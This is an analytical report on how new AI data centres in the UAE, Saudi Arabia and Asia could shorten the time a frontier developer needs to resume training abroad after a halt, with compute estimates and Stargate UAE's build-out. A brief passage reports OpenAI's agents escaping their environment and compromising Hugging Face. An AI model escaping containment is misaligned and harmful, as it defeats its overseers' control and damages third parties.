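# AI data centres in the Gulf and Asia, and how quickly a frontier developer could find a foreign home for training

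## What the relocation window is and why foreign capacity affects it

Companies train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, in very large data centres full of specialised chips. Most of those data centres are in the United States, but governments and companies are now building others in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and elsewhere in Asia, some of which could in time rival the American ones in scale. These sites matter to how a government might halt or slow AI development because they affect how quickly a frontier developer could resume training abroad if it was ordered to stop or feared such an order.

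That length of time, the *relocation window*, runs from the developer's decision to leave a country to the restart of its training in another. In that time the developer has to find and secure enough data centre capacity that has power and chips and that it is allowed to use. The time this takes is the *search time*. The developer also has to move the model and the data, get its software running on unfamiliar machines, and move the people who can run it. The later sections estimate only the search time.

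Moving the model is technically the easiest step. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trillion weights at two bytes each make a two-terabyte file, which a line of 10 gigabits per second carries in under half an hour. A petabyte of training data takes about nine days on the same line. The obstacles to moving them are legal. Getting the software running takes longer, because engineers must adapt their code to the new chips and network, remove faulty parts and test the system before starting a long run. Staff also need visas and housing. Unlike these steps, search time may not shorten with effort alone. If no suitable data centre stands empty, the developer has to build one, which can mean waiting for electricity. In the US, new AI campuses can wait years for it, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

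The four jobs are the search, moving the model and data, the bring-up and moving people, and they partly overlap. Bring-up cannot start until the developer has the machines, but files and people can travel during other work. The window is therefore at least as long as the search plus the bring-up, and at most as long as all four jobs combined. With invented figures of 12 months for the search, 1 for moving the model and data, 2 for the bring-up and 3 for moving people, the window is 14 to 18 months. Shortening the search to 6 months reduces it to 8 to 12 months. Each month cut from the search shortens the window by a month, unless something else, such as a travel ban on key staff, holds the developer up for longer.

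The length of the relocation window matters because AI developers' leads over one another are short. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, said in late November that US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. A developer that needed 18 months to restart training abroad would probably return well behind any rival the order had not affected. One that needed eight might think the move worthwhile if it expected the halt at home to last longer than that. The window also matters to the government, because a halt in one country stops a determined developer only for as long as the window lasts.

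Little computing capacity is available abroad at present. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), drawing on 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance at roughly three-quarters and China's at about 15 per cent. (GPUs are the chips on which most AI runs.) All other countries together have about a tenth. China would be an unlikely host for a US company, so a developer leaving the US would have to search within that tenth, much of which other customers already use. New sites in the Gulf and Asia would add to the capacity outside the US and China.

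### Clusters, megawatts and build stages

A training cluster is a large set of chips, joined by a fast network, that work on one model at the same time. In each step, every chip computes its share, then the chips exchange results. The next step can't begin until the exchange finishes, so a slow link anywhere leaves expensive hardware idle. Large training runs therefore work best when the chips sit close together, and The National notes that splitting a cluster between sites can reduce performance. Ten 100-megawatt sites are a poor substitute for a single one-gigawatt site.

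Megawatts (MW) are the common measure of a data centre's size because electricity limits how many chips a site can run and because builders announce their projects in megawatts. Chip counts are harder to compare, since each generation of chip does far more work than the last. Some of a site's power goes to cooling and other overheads. A site that draws 130 MW and uses 30 MW for overheads has an *IT load* of 100 MW, and only the IT load is used for training. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per megawatt, so the power a frontier run needs depends on which chips the site uses. A site drawing one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, whereas all the data centres in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures cited by The National.

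Announcements also combine capacity at different stages. *Live* capacity is running, capacity *under construction* is being built, and *planned* capacity has only been announced or approved. The largest Gulf project shows how much the three can differ. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the 5 GW UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi was under construction and that its first 200 MW would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By late October The National was describing everything beyond the first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, as still on paper. It expected the first 200 MW before the end of the year, but said it was unclear how far the phase had progressed. So at most 1,000 MW of the announced 5,000 MW was being built, and a developer might hope to see only 200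 MW, or 4 per cent, running soon. Other customers may already have booked some of that.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Relocation has become less hypothetical over the past year. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that during the summer OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that ever become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, then coordination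 among democratic countries, then a global effort, and added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". President Donald Trump rejected the idea, answering that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) traces his refusal to a view of AI as a contest with China. On 30 November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

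All of these pauses were voluntary, and a developer that pauses by choice has no reason to relocate. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have ordered a frontier developer to stop training. The nearest case dates from 12 June, when the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality, according to Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*. The order did not restrict training, but two of its features bear on relocation. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), so a developer that waits for an order before looking for a foreign site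 may have to stop work before it finds one. The department also acted through export controls, which would govern sending a model's weights abroad.

An order to stop training would require either a change of position by the White House or a new law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would allow such an order in certain cases, although it calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The legislation would block the training of models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Garekar found Congress divided and inactive on AI in September, so such a law does not look imminent.

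### The forecast and the writing nearest to it

By the late 2020s, the new data centres in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and other Asian countries may be large enough for frontier training. If so, a developer that wanted or needed to leave its home country could find a new training site faster than it could today.

The best reason to believe this is that chips are arriving. Al Otaiba said in May that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE and that more were on the way, and in July the US moved the country into its export-control category for close partners. The best reason to doubt it is that every one of those chips has an owner, most came under conditions set by the US government, and many have a *tenant*, a company that has already contracted to use them. The Abu Dhabi group G42 is building Stargate UAE with partners including OpenAI and Oracle. A rival of OpenAI that moved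 to Abu Dhabi in a hurry would find the capacity already taken, and OpenAI would find a data centre tied to American companies at several points.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate, in months, of how much the new sites would shorten the search. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how the world might halt AI, considers a halt that starts in the US alone, with the country's lead over China buying time to negotiate an international one. It asks how soon the halt would have to become international, and whether other countries could catch up through large computing capacity of their own or by obtaining model weights from US developers. It leaves both questions open. The relocation window partly answers the first, because it limits how long a US-only halt would bind a US company. The agenda also lists building data centres in the US and allied democracies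 as one way to keep AI development centralised in the US, but the Gulf monarchies are not democracies.

Other writers on compute governance, the field that studies how to control AI through its hardware, examine the means of control but do not estimate how quickly a developer could move abroad. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for cutting off computing power to dangerous training runs. If it worked everywhere, a developer would have nowhere to relocate to. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviews 775 data centres outside the US and treats American companies that operate sites abroad as a possible second means of US control, after chip export controls. It finds that sites with no US operator account for 52 per cent of the value. Sites with a US operator, nearly half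 of foreign capacity by value, may therefore offer a developer leaving the US less protection than their location suggests.

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is the fullest treatment of an actual departure. To escape US leverage, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. Carrying controlled chips out of the country counts as an export, which the president can forbid without asking Congress. The company could not leave secretly, because smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand and it would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. The president could also use emergency economic powers to freeze the payments and block the transfer of model weights.

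Foreign data centres weaken one step in that argument. Chips already in Abu Dhabi left the US lawfully before anyone decided to relocate, so nobody has to move them across a border when the company leaves. Redwood Research anticipates this objection and argues that even a company with large sites abroad would need new chips, and that Washington could press the manufacturers, who depend on American equipment and software, to cut the company off. That seems right over several years but is less convincing for the first months, since an installed cluster keeps running without replacements. The freeze on payments is the harder problem, because a tenant that cannot pay quickly loses its place unless a host government that wants the developer there covers the cost.

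Whether Washington would use these powers is partly a guess about politics, but recent signs point towards Redwood Research's view. On 20 November Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). He made the threat at a news conference, not in a rule, and it is hard to reconcile with the Abu Dhabi campus, which the US and the UAE unveiled during his visit to the UAE. In remarks reported the same day, he also warned that builders who fail to win approval at home will "go someplace else", as NDTV Profit's *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution': Trump Praises Anthropic's Record IPO* (2026) quotes him. A president who worries about that is unlikely to let a frontier developer leave unopposed. Any figure for search time therefore applies to a departure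 that the home government fails to stop, either because its powers are weaker than Washington's or because the developer moved its training before anyone drafted the order.

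## How much computing a developer would have to find abroad

How long the search takes depends on how much computing the developer is looking for, which can reasonably be set in two ways. The *absolute threshold* is the capacity needed to repeat a training run of a stated size in a stated time, for example a run as large as the biggest of 2025 in 90 days. The *relative threshold* is the capacity needed to match the largest clusters running anywhere at that date. The two lead to opposite conclusions about the late 2020s, because a run of fixed size gets easier to host every year as chips improve and sites multiply, while the largest cluster keeps growing.

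### Repeating a run of known size

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 2e25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. It took about 5e26 FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4.

Larger runs have very probably happened since, but developers publish too little for outsiders to count them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Two rough calculations suggest that a 2026 run of 1e27 to 3e27 FLOP is plausible, though outsiders cannot confirm it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and applying that rate to Grok 4's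 figure gives 2.5e27 FLOP by mid-2026. The largest cluster in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, could have done about 1.2e27 FLOP in 90 days if it worked in 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

The time a run takes follows from a simple formula:

days = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

The last figure is the number of seconds in a day. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips wait for data from memory and each other, and because parts fail.

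The planned first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold roughly 100,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. At 2.5e15 FLOP per second each and 35 per cent utilisation, they would do about 7.6e24 FLOP a day. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take less than three days, and one the size of Grok 4's about 66 days. With only 35,000 of the chips, a developer would need 189 days for the Grok 4-sized run.

The estimate above assumes that each GB300 chip runs at 2.5e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit numbers, half the speed NVIDIA lists. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 chips at 360 petaFLOPS (3.6e17 FLOP per second) in 16-bit numbers, or 5e15 per chip, and at 720 petaFLOPS in 8-bit numbers, or 1e16 per chip. Its description of the chip labels the 8-bit rate "sparse" and gives a "dense" rate half as high. A sparse rate assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications because the numbers are zero, which ordinary training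 does not allow. The dense 16-bit rate is therefore also half the listed one, or 2.5e15. Developers have begun to train partly in 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. A run done entirely that way would take 33 days, so the estimate of 66 days is cautious in this respect.

Utilisation matters about as much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumed 40 per cent when estimating how much computing past runs had needed. A team using unfamiliar machines might achieve less than that at first.

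| Days to complete 5e26 FLOP | 25% utilisation | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 GB300 chips | 93 | 66 | 46 |
| 35,000 GB300 chips | 265 | 189 | 132 |

The number of chips that fit into 200 MW is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power of a GB300 server at 1,944 watts per chip, so the servers for 100,000 chips draw 194 MW. Networking and other computing equipment add about 14 per cent, for a total of 222 MW. If the announced 200 MW covers only the computing equipment, the site holds about 90,000 chips and the run takes 73 days. If it also has to cover cooling, the site may hold only about 64,000 chips, and the run takes 103 days. Epoch AI's estimate supports the larger number. It expects the first part of Stargate UAE to have computing power equal to 250,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. One GB300 does the 8-bit work of about two and a half H100s,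 so that is close to 100,000 GB300s.

The formula also gives the size of site a developer would need. To complete 5e26 FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, it needs about 73,000 GB300s, or an IT load of about 160 MW. If it can wait nine months, about 24,000 chips and 55 MW are enough. According to Epoch AI, nine months is close to the longest run that makes economic sense. The relocation window doesn't include training time, but the length of the run determines which sites are worth considering.

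On this measure, one site of modest size by current standards would be enough. But Grok 4's run was the largest known in 2025, and matching it will mean less each year. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If a developer moved abroad and repeated a 2025 run in 2028, dozens of others would already have done the same. A run of 2.5e27 FLOP would take the same 100,000 chips about 330 days, which is longer than the nine-month limit.

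### Matching the largest clusters

The relative threshold starts from the clusters that exist now. In March 2025 the largest that Pilz and colleagues could identify was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which needed about 300 MW. By November 2026 three sites each needed more than twice as much. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. About four in five of these estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the three is uncertain. The scale is more certain, with the largest clusters now drawing roughly a gigawatt, five times as much as the first part of Stargate UAE.

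The ranking also depends on the measure. Colossus 2 has the most computing power, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, but New Carlisle has more electricity. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which do about a quarter less work per megawatt than the other chips in Anthropic's fleet.

Pilz and colleagues studied 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. The power that such systems needed doubled every year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.2 times. Growth since then fits the trend, as power rose from 300 MW in 2025 to 1,037 MW 20 months later, doubling about every 11 months, although the 2025 figure includes cooling and the 2026 one does not. Starting from Colossus, they had projected 1 GW for June 2027, 2 GW for June 2028 and 5 GW for June 2029. The industry reached 1 GW about seven months early.

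The table below assumes that the largest cluster's power keeps doubling every year from November 2026. It compares that projection with the largest projects that Epoch AI tracks, which it includes only once construction has started and completion looks likely.

| Date | If power doubles every year | Largest tracked project due by then |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | 2.1 GW | about 1.5 GW (Colossus 2) |
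| Late 2028 | 4.1 GW | about 2.3 GW (Microsoft, Wisconsin) |
| Late 2029 | 8.3 GW | none larger so far |

A foreign site with an IT load of 1 GW would pass the absolute threshold many times over but fall far short of the relative one in late 2028. Filled with GB300s, it would hold about 450,000 chips and complete a Grok 4-sized run in 15 days. It would match the largest cluster in the world today, but in late 2028 it would be a quarter of the size of the largest if the doubling continued, or 44 per cent if only the tracked projects were built.

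Megawatts also understate how fast an installed site falls behind. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading systems' computing per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, a GB300 site finished in late 2026 would do little more than half the work per megawatt of one finished two years later. This is one reason computing power has grown faster than electricity use. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A relocated developer that could not buy new chips would lose ground even if its host had plenty of power.

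The doubling may well slow. The best evidence is the gap between the table's columns. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a 4 GW cluster running in late 2028 would have to be under construction about now, and Epoch AI isn't tracking one. Developers could still surprise its researchers by expanding existing sites. The 2029 figure is still possible because builders have time to start. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main limit. A 9 GW cluster in 2030 would use as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce, more than any industrial site now draws, and would probably face trouble with permits, equipment and local opposition.

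Money and chips could run short too. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing faster than the chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI points out in its article on frontier labs that this cannot go on indefinitely. Once their growth depends on total chip production, quadrupling their computing every year would require AI capital spending, already near $1 trillion, to more than double annually.

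Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and on current trends they will reach the nine-month limit around 2027. After that, developers can get more FLOP only from more or better chips, which could make clusters grow faster. But developers could also spread a run over several sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did with Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Pilz and colleagues expect this practice to spread as power becomes scarce. If it does, a developer abroad could combine several smaller sites, as long as fast links connected them, and its rivals at home could do the same on a larger scale.

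A US-wide halt to frontier training would lower the relative threshold for any developer that escaped it, because that threshold assumes that the largest clusters keep training frontier models. If Washington stopped only one company, its American rivals would continue on their gigawatt sites. Under a national halt, those sites might go on serving customers while the main competition in training came from China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is some 105,000 H100 equivalents, less than half of what Epoch AI expects from the first part of Stargate UAE. Chinese companies have other sites, so Horinger alone understates the country's capacity.

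### Computing for everything except the final run

A developer uses a large cluster for much more than one run. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. By that ratio, a foreign site a tenth the size of the leader's could host a frontier run. Grok 4 is a reason not to rely on the ratio, because a run of 5e26 FLOP would have occupied the whole of Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, for about 72 days at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit numbers. The ratio comes from a period when the biggest clusters had ample spare capacity, and it may not hold in the next one.

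The rest of the computing goes to customers and to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier, and that it used roughly half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and half for research and development. In 2024, most of the research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, the final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing, or under about 475 MW. To continue all of its research abroad, the company would have needed about 950 MW.

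Experiments take so much computing because teams test many training recipes on a small scale and commit to a long run only when one works. A mistake in a long run would waste far more computing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives Grok 4 as a possible example of a model trained without enough experiments. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, and some suspect that it lacked improvements other companies had found through experiments. That explanation is unconfirmed and the comparison is more than a year old, but it suggests that a developer with only enough computing for the final run would soon be using an outdated recipe.

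Reinforcement learning adds to the computing a developer needs. In this stage a model attempts tasks over and over, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the work consists of running the model, so developers can spread it across sites more easily than the first stage of training, which needs tightly linked chips. AI agents that do research by writing code and running experiments are also easier to spread out, because each needs only a small part of a site. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That figure measures value rather than chips, and such growth can't last long, since a year of it would mean a 4,000-fold increase. Even so, a shortage of computing slows research more when it relies on agents than it did when people wrote all the code.

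A developer looking abroad would need a lot of computing in total, but a much smaller part of it would have to be in one place. The final training run needs a single big site or a few well-connected ones. Experiments, reinforcement learning and research agents could run on ordinary rented capacity in several countries.

How much computing a developer would have to keep to stay at the frontier is a matter of judgement, and the available figures vary widely. The upper end is based on the leading developers. Some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If half of that goes to research, a leader moving all its research would need up to 3 GW at the end of 2026 and perhaps 6 GW a year later. No single site under construction anywhere is that large.

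The lower end is based on SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the smallest of the five leading developers in Epoch AI's estimates. It had about 615,000 H100 equivalents for all purposes at the end of 2025. GB300s providing the same computing would need roughly 540 MW. If this minimum tripled each year, as OpenAI's power capacity did in 2024 and 2025, it would reach 1.6 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 5 GW at the end of 2027. These figures are for a company's whole fleet, however, which could be spread across many sites instead of a single cluster.

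A developer might need less computing if it accepted a place slightly behind the leaders. Chinese companies have much less computing than American ones but stay within six to 12 months of them, on Amodei's estimate, partly because followers can copy what leaders have already shown to work. A relocated company could do the same. Following would make more sense for a company that expected a halt at home to last for years than for one that hoped to overtake rivals that had never stopped.

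The amount would also depend on how the order was worded. A halt on training alone would leave the developer's home data centres free to serve customers, and the income could help pay for the move. A halt that applied only above a set size or capability, like the law Amodei proposes, might also leave most experiments legal at home. The developer would then need foreign capacity only for its largest runs, somewhere between the 160 MW needed to repeat Grok 4's training in 90 days and the several hundred megawatts that OpenAI's final runs may have used in 2025. If the order covered frontier model research in general, the developer would again need gigawatts abroad.

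## What is being built in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The first Gulf site likely to pass the absolute threshold is the opening 200 MW of Stargate UAE, which G42 has promised for 2026. If all the power goes to computing equipment, the site could repeat Grok 4's training in about 73 days. Saudi Arabia has larger targets than the UAE, but the Saudi projects that have reached a building site or a tender are in blocks of about 100 MW, and the one with a published date opens in late 2027 at the earliest.

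### The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi

Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build 5 GW of data centres on 10 square miles and operate them with several American companies. The two presidents broke ground that day on only the first phase, a 1 GW data centre. That phase, now called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story.

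The partners designed the campus mainly to serve users. The Commerce Department said American cloud companies could use it to reach, with little delay, the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 km. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished first phase could connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the most advanced models. The same chips can train models or run them, but a large training run needs faster links between racks than serving users does. It isn't publicly clear which kind of network the partners are installing, so a developer that wanted to train there might have to upgrade it first.

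Building has gone quickly. In October 2025 G42 said that the first 200 MW would come online in 2026. By February 2026 the contractor ALEC had put up the structures and was well into the mechanical, electrical and plumbing work, according to a statement to the Dubai stock market that Zawya reported. The first Nvidia processors reached the country in the spring, but nobody has published how many. A full 200 MW would take about 1,250 racks of 72 chips, so a first batch is weak evidence that the halls are nearly full.

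Greg Jasmin, chief commercial officer of Khazna, which builds G42's data centres, gave the fullest account of the site to Khaleej Times in August (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). He said that within about 12 months of the announcement, Khazna had enclosed two 100 MW buildings, put equipment on their roofs and begun installation inside. He also said that in almost 30 years in the industry he had never seen a project of that scale move so fast. Jasmin sells space to customers, so he has reason to sound confident, but his dates fit ALEC's statement to its shareholders.

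Jasmin also said that Khazna was on track to hand over capacity to customers this year. Khazna provides the building, power and cooling. The customer still has to install any missing racks, connect them, and run tests until the faulty parts are found. Some of that work can overlap with construction, but a building handed over in December might not be ready for a long training run until well into 2027.

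As of early December, neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have announced that the first 200 MW is running. In November the Gulf Data Centre Association, a trade body, still expected it to open in the last quarter of the year, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud company Core42, talked at length about the country's AI infrastructure in an interview in Gulf News' *Pioneering AI* on 2 December, the UAE's national day, but announced no opening. The national day would have been an obvious moment to announce one, but operators sometimes start up quietly, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove a delay.

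Some reports from June give a much bigger figure for the end of the year. An official account of a visit to Washington by Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs the UAE's Executive Affairs Authority, described a 500 MW first phase that was expected to be operational before the end of 2026. The account was published in Zawya's *UAE, US deepen investment in key sectors*. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's money man pledges accelerated US investment* also gave the 500 MW figure, and a trade-press article in Zawya (2026) attributed it to officials. The National's *On Washington visit, UAE's Khaldoon Al Mubarak discusses partnerships, investments and AI* (2026) covers the same meetings but does not include the figure.

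No official seems to have explained the 500 MW figure, and it matches nothing else known about the site. The first phase is 1 GW. The UAE's ambassador gave 200 MW for its first part in May, and Khazna and Reuters gave the same number in August and September. The trade association counts 416.5 MW under construction in the entire UAE, which would fall short of 500 MW even if all of it belonged to Stargate and opened by New Year. The safer figure is therefore 200 MW. The difference would matter to a developer, because 500 MW of GB300s could repeat Grok 4's run in about 29 days, while 200 MW would take about 73.

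### The other 800 megawatts of the first phase

After the first 200 MW, the target schedule adds 250 MW every quarter, according to the association. That would bring the site to 950 MW in the third quarter of 2027 and past 1 GW in the fourth.

Khazna's figures are hard to reconcile with Stargate's target schedule. Jasmin said in August that the company had around 300 MW live in the UAE and almost 370 MW under construction or being tested, and that almost 700 MW would be live in another 12 to 14 months. By then, in autumn 2027, Stargate alone should have 700 to 950 MW if it meets its targets. The forecast and the schedule can both be right only if Khazna leaves most of Stargate out of its total. If Khazna includes it, the company expects to add at most 370 MW by then, and Stargate's first 200 MW probably makes up more than half of that.

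The association's figures suggest that Khazna includes it. They put Khazna's share of the construction under way at 360 MW, which leaves less than 60 MW for all other builders in the country combined. A further 800 MW doesn't fit into those figures. Crews may still have cleared the ground or laid foundations for it, since the association may count a building only from a later stage. But the evidence for a fast second half of the first phase is a schedule, whereas the first 200 MW already has two enclosed buildings.

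Capacity that does open in 2027 will already have users. Jasmin said Khazna had leased all of the coming 700 MW, and the association reports that customers have taken everything the company is building. The 2025 agreement between the two governments also reserves the campus's computing for large American cloud companies and approved providers.

### Electricity for the campus

Power supply should not delay the first 200 MW. Running all year, they would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours, or 1 per cent of the 173 terawatt-hours that Wood Mackenzie estimates the UAE consumed in 2025. The finished first phase would use about 5 per cent and the full campus about 25 per cent. No national grid has that much to spare, so the later stages need new power stations.

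The UAE is building two power projects that matter for the first phase. The state-backed companies Taqa and Emirates Water and Electricity Company (Ewec) are building a $980 million, 1 GW gas-fired plant at Al Dhafra, near the campus, specifically to supply data centres, according to The National. Ewec is also working with Masdar, the state renewable energy company, on a $6.1 billion project that will use 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply 1 GW day and night from 2027.

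The solar project needs five times as much panel capacity as it delivers because panels produce nothing at night. Supplying 1 GW around the clock takes 24 gigawatt-hours a day. Ignoring losses, 5.2 GW of panels can generate that in the equivalent of about four and a half hours at full output. The batteries can supply the full 1 GW for 19 hours. Nobody has built such a project on this scale, so the 2027 date is less certain than a date for a gas plant would be.

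Together the two projects add 2 GW of steady supply. That is enough for Stargate's 1 GW of computing and its cooling, although other customers on the same grid will want some of it. Supply for the remaining 4 GW is further off. Taweelah C, a 2.6 GW gas plant, secured its financing in November and should start operating in 2029, according to Khaleej Times' *Taweelah C* (2026). It will mainly make up for drops in solar output, and Ewec expects demand from a growing population as well as from data centres. Power for a campus of several gigawatts therefore looks unlikely before the end of the decade unless the UAE finances more plants soon.

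In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. This gives it an advantage over the US, where developers wait in a grid-connection queue that now holds about 2,300 GW of projects. It also makes a relocating developer dependent on the government. According to Wood Mackenzie, the UAE does not let companies buy electricity directly from a generator under a private contract, so a newcomer couldn't commission its own solar farm to supply its data centre and would have to persuade the state utility to provide the power. The government could arrange this faster than almost any other if it wanted the developer there, but it could also leave the developer waiting.

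Electricity prices would matter much less than timing. The association estimates that data centres pay about 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi and 11 cents in Dubai. At the Abu Dhabi rate, 1 GW for a year costs about $610 million, or about 2% of the cluster's $30 billion cost.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Since February 2026 the Gulf has been a war zone. After American and Israeli airstrikes on its territory, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbouring states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon said that drones had hit the two UAE sites directly, damaging the structures and disrupting their power supply.

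The Straits Times reported that on 11 September, about six months after the strikes, Amazon's updates still showed disruption to its cloud services in the region. A cloud region is in some ways harder to restore than a single cluster, because thousands of customers depend on many connected services, and a company may put off repairs while attacks continue. Even so, six months is twice the length of a 90-day training run. A developer whose foreign site took similar damage would probably lose the rest of its run there and have to look for another site.

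Iran has named Stargate UAE as a possible target. In April its armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. In October, according to The National, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, warned that Iran could strike data centres and AI facilities across the region if the fighting resumed.

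Khazna says the war has not slowed it down. Jasmin told Khaleej Times that all its existing data centres kept running throughout and that the campus had no delivery problems because Khazna had bought equipment early. Hundreds of items were already in weatherproof storage on the site when the fighting disrupted supplies, but equipment for the later stages still has to reach the Gulf. The rest of the market seems to have done worse. According to Al Bayan, the trade association found that the Gulf states added little capacity in 2026, which it blamed on geopolitical trouble that had disrupted some projects. It still expects the sites now under construction to double the market by 2027 or early 2028.

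### The plan to spread the campus out

The war has changed plans for the 4 GW beyond the first phase. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the project, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials began the review soon after the first Iranian attacks. They are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, interceptors against drones and missiles, and electronic jamming. Facilities holding the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be built inside mountains in the north and north-east, in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah.

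G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that it kept the specifics under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. This does not rule out the reported review, since the first phase could be on schedule while officials redraw everything after it. Two of Reuters' sources said that construction of the first phase was continuing, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and that the rest would go to several locations. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and dates. In May the ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, had promised that the country would "harden what needs hardening", which gives the reported review some on-the-record support.

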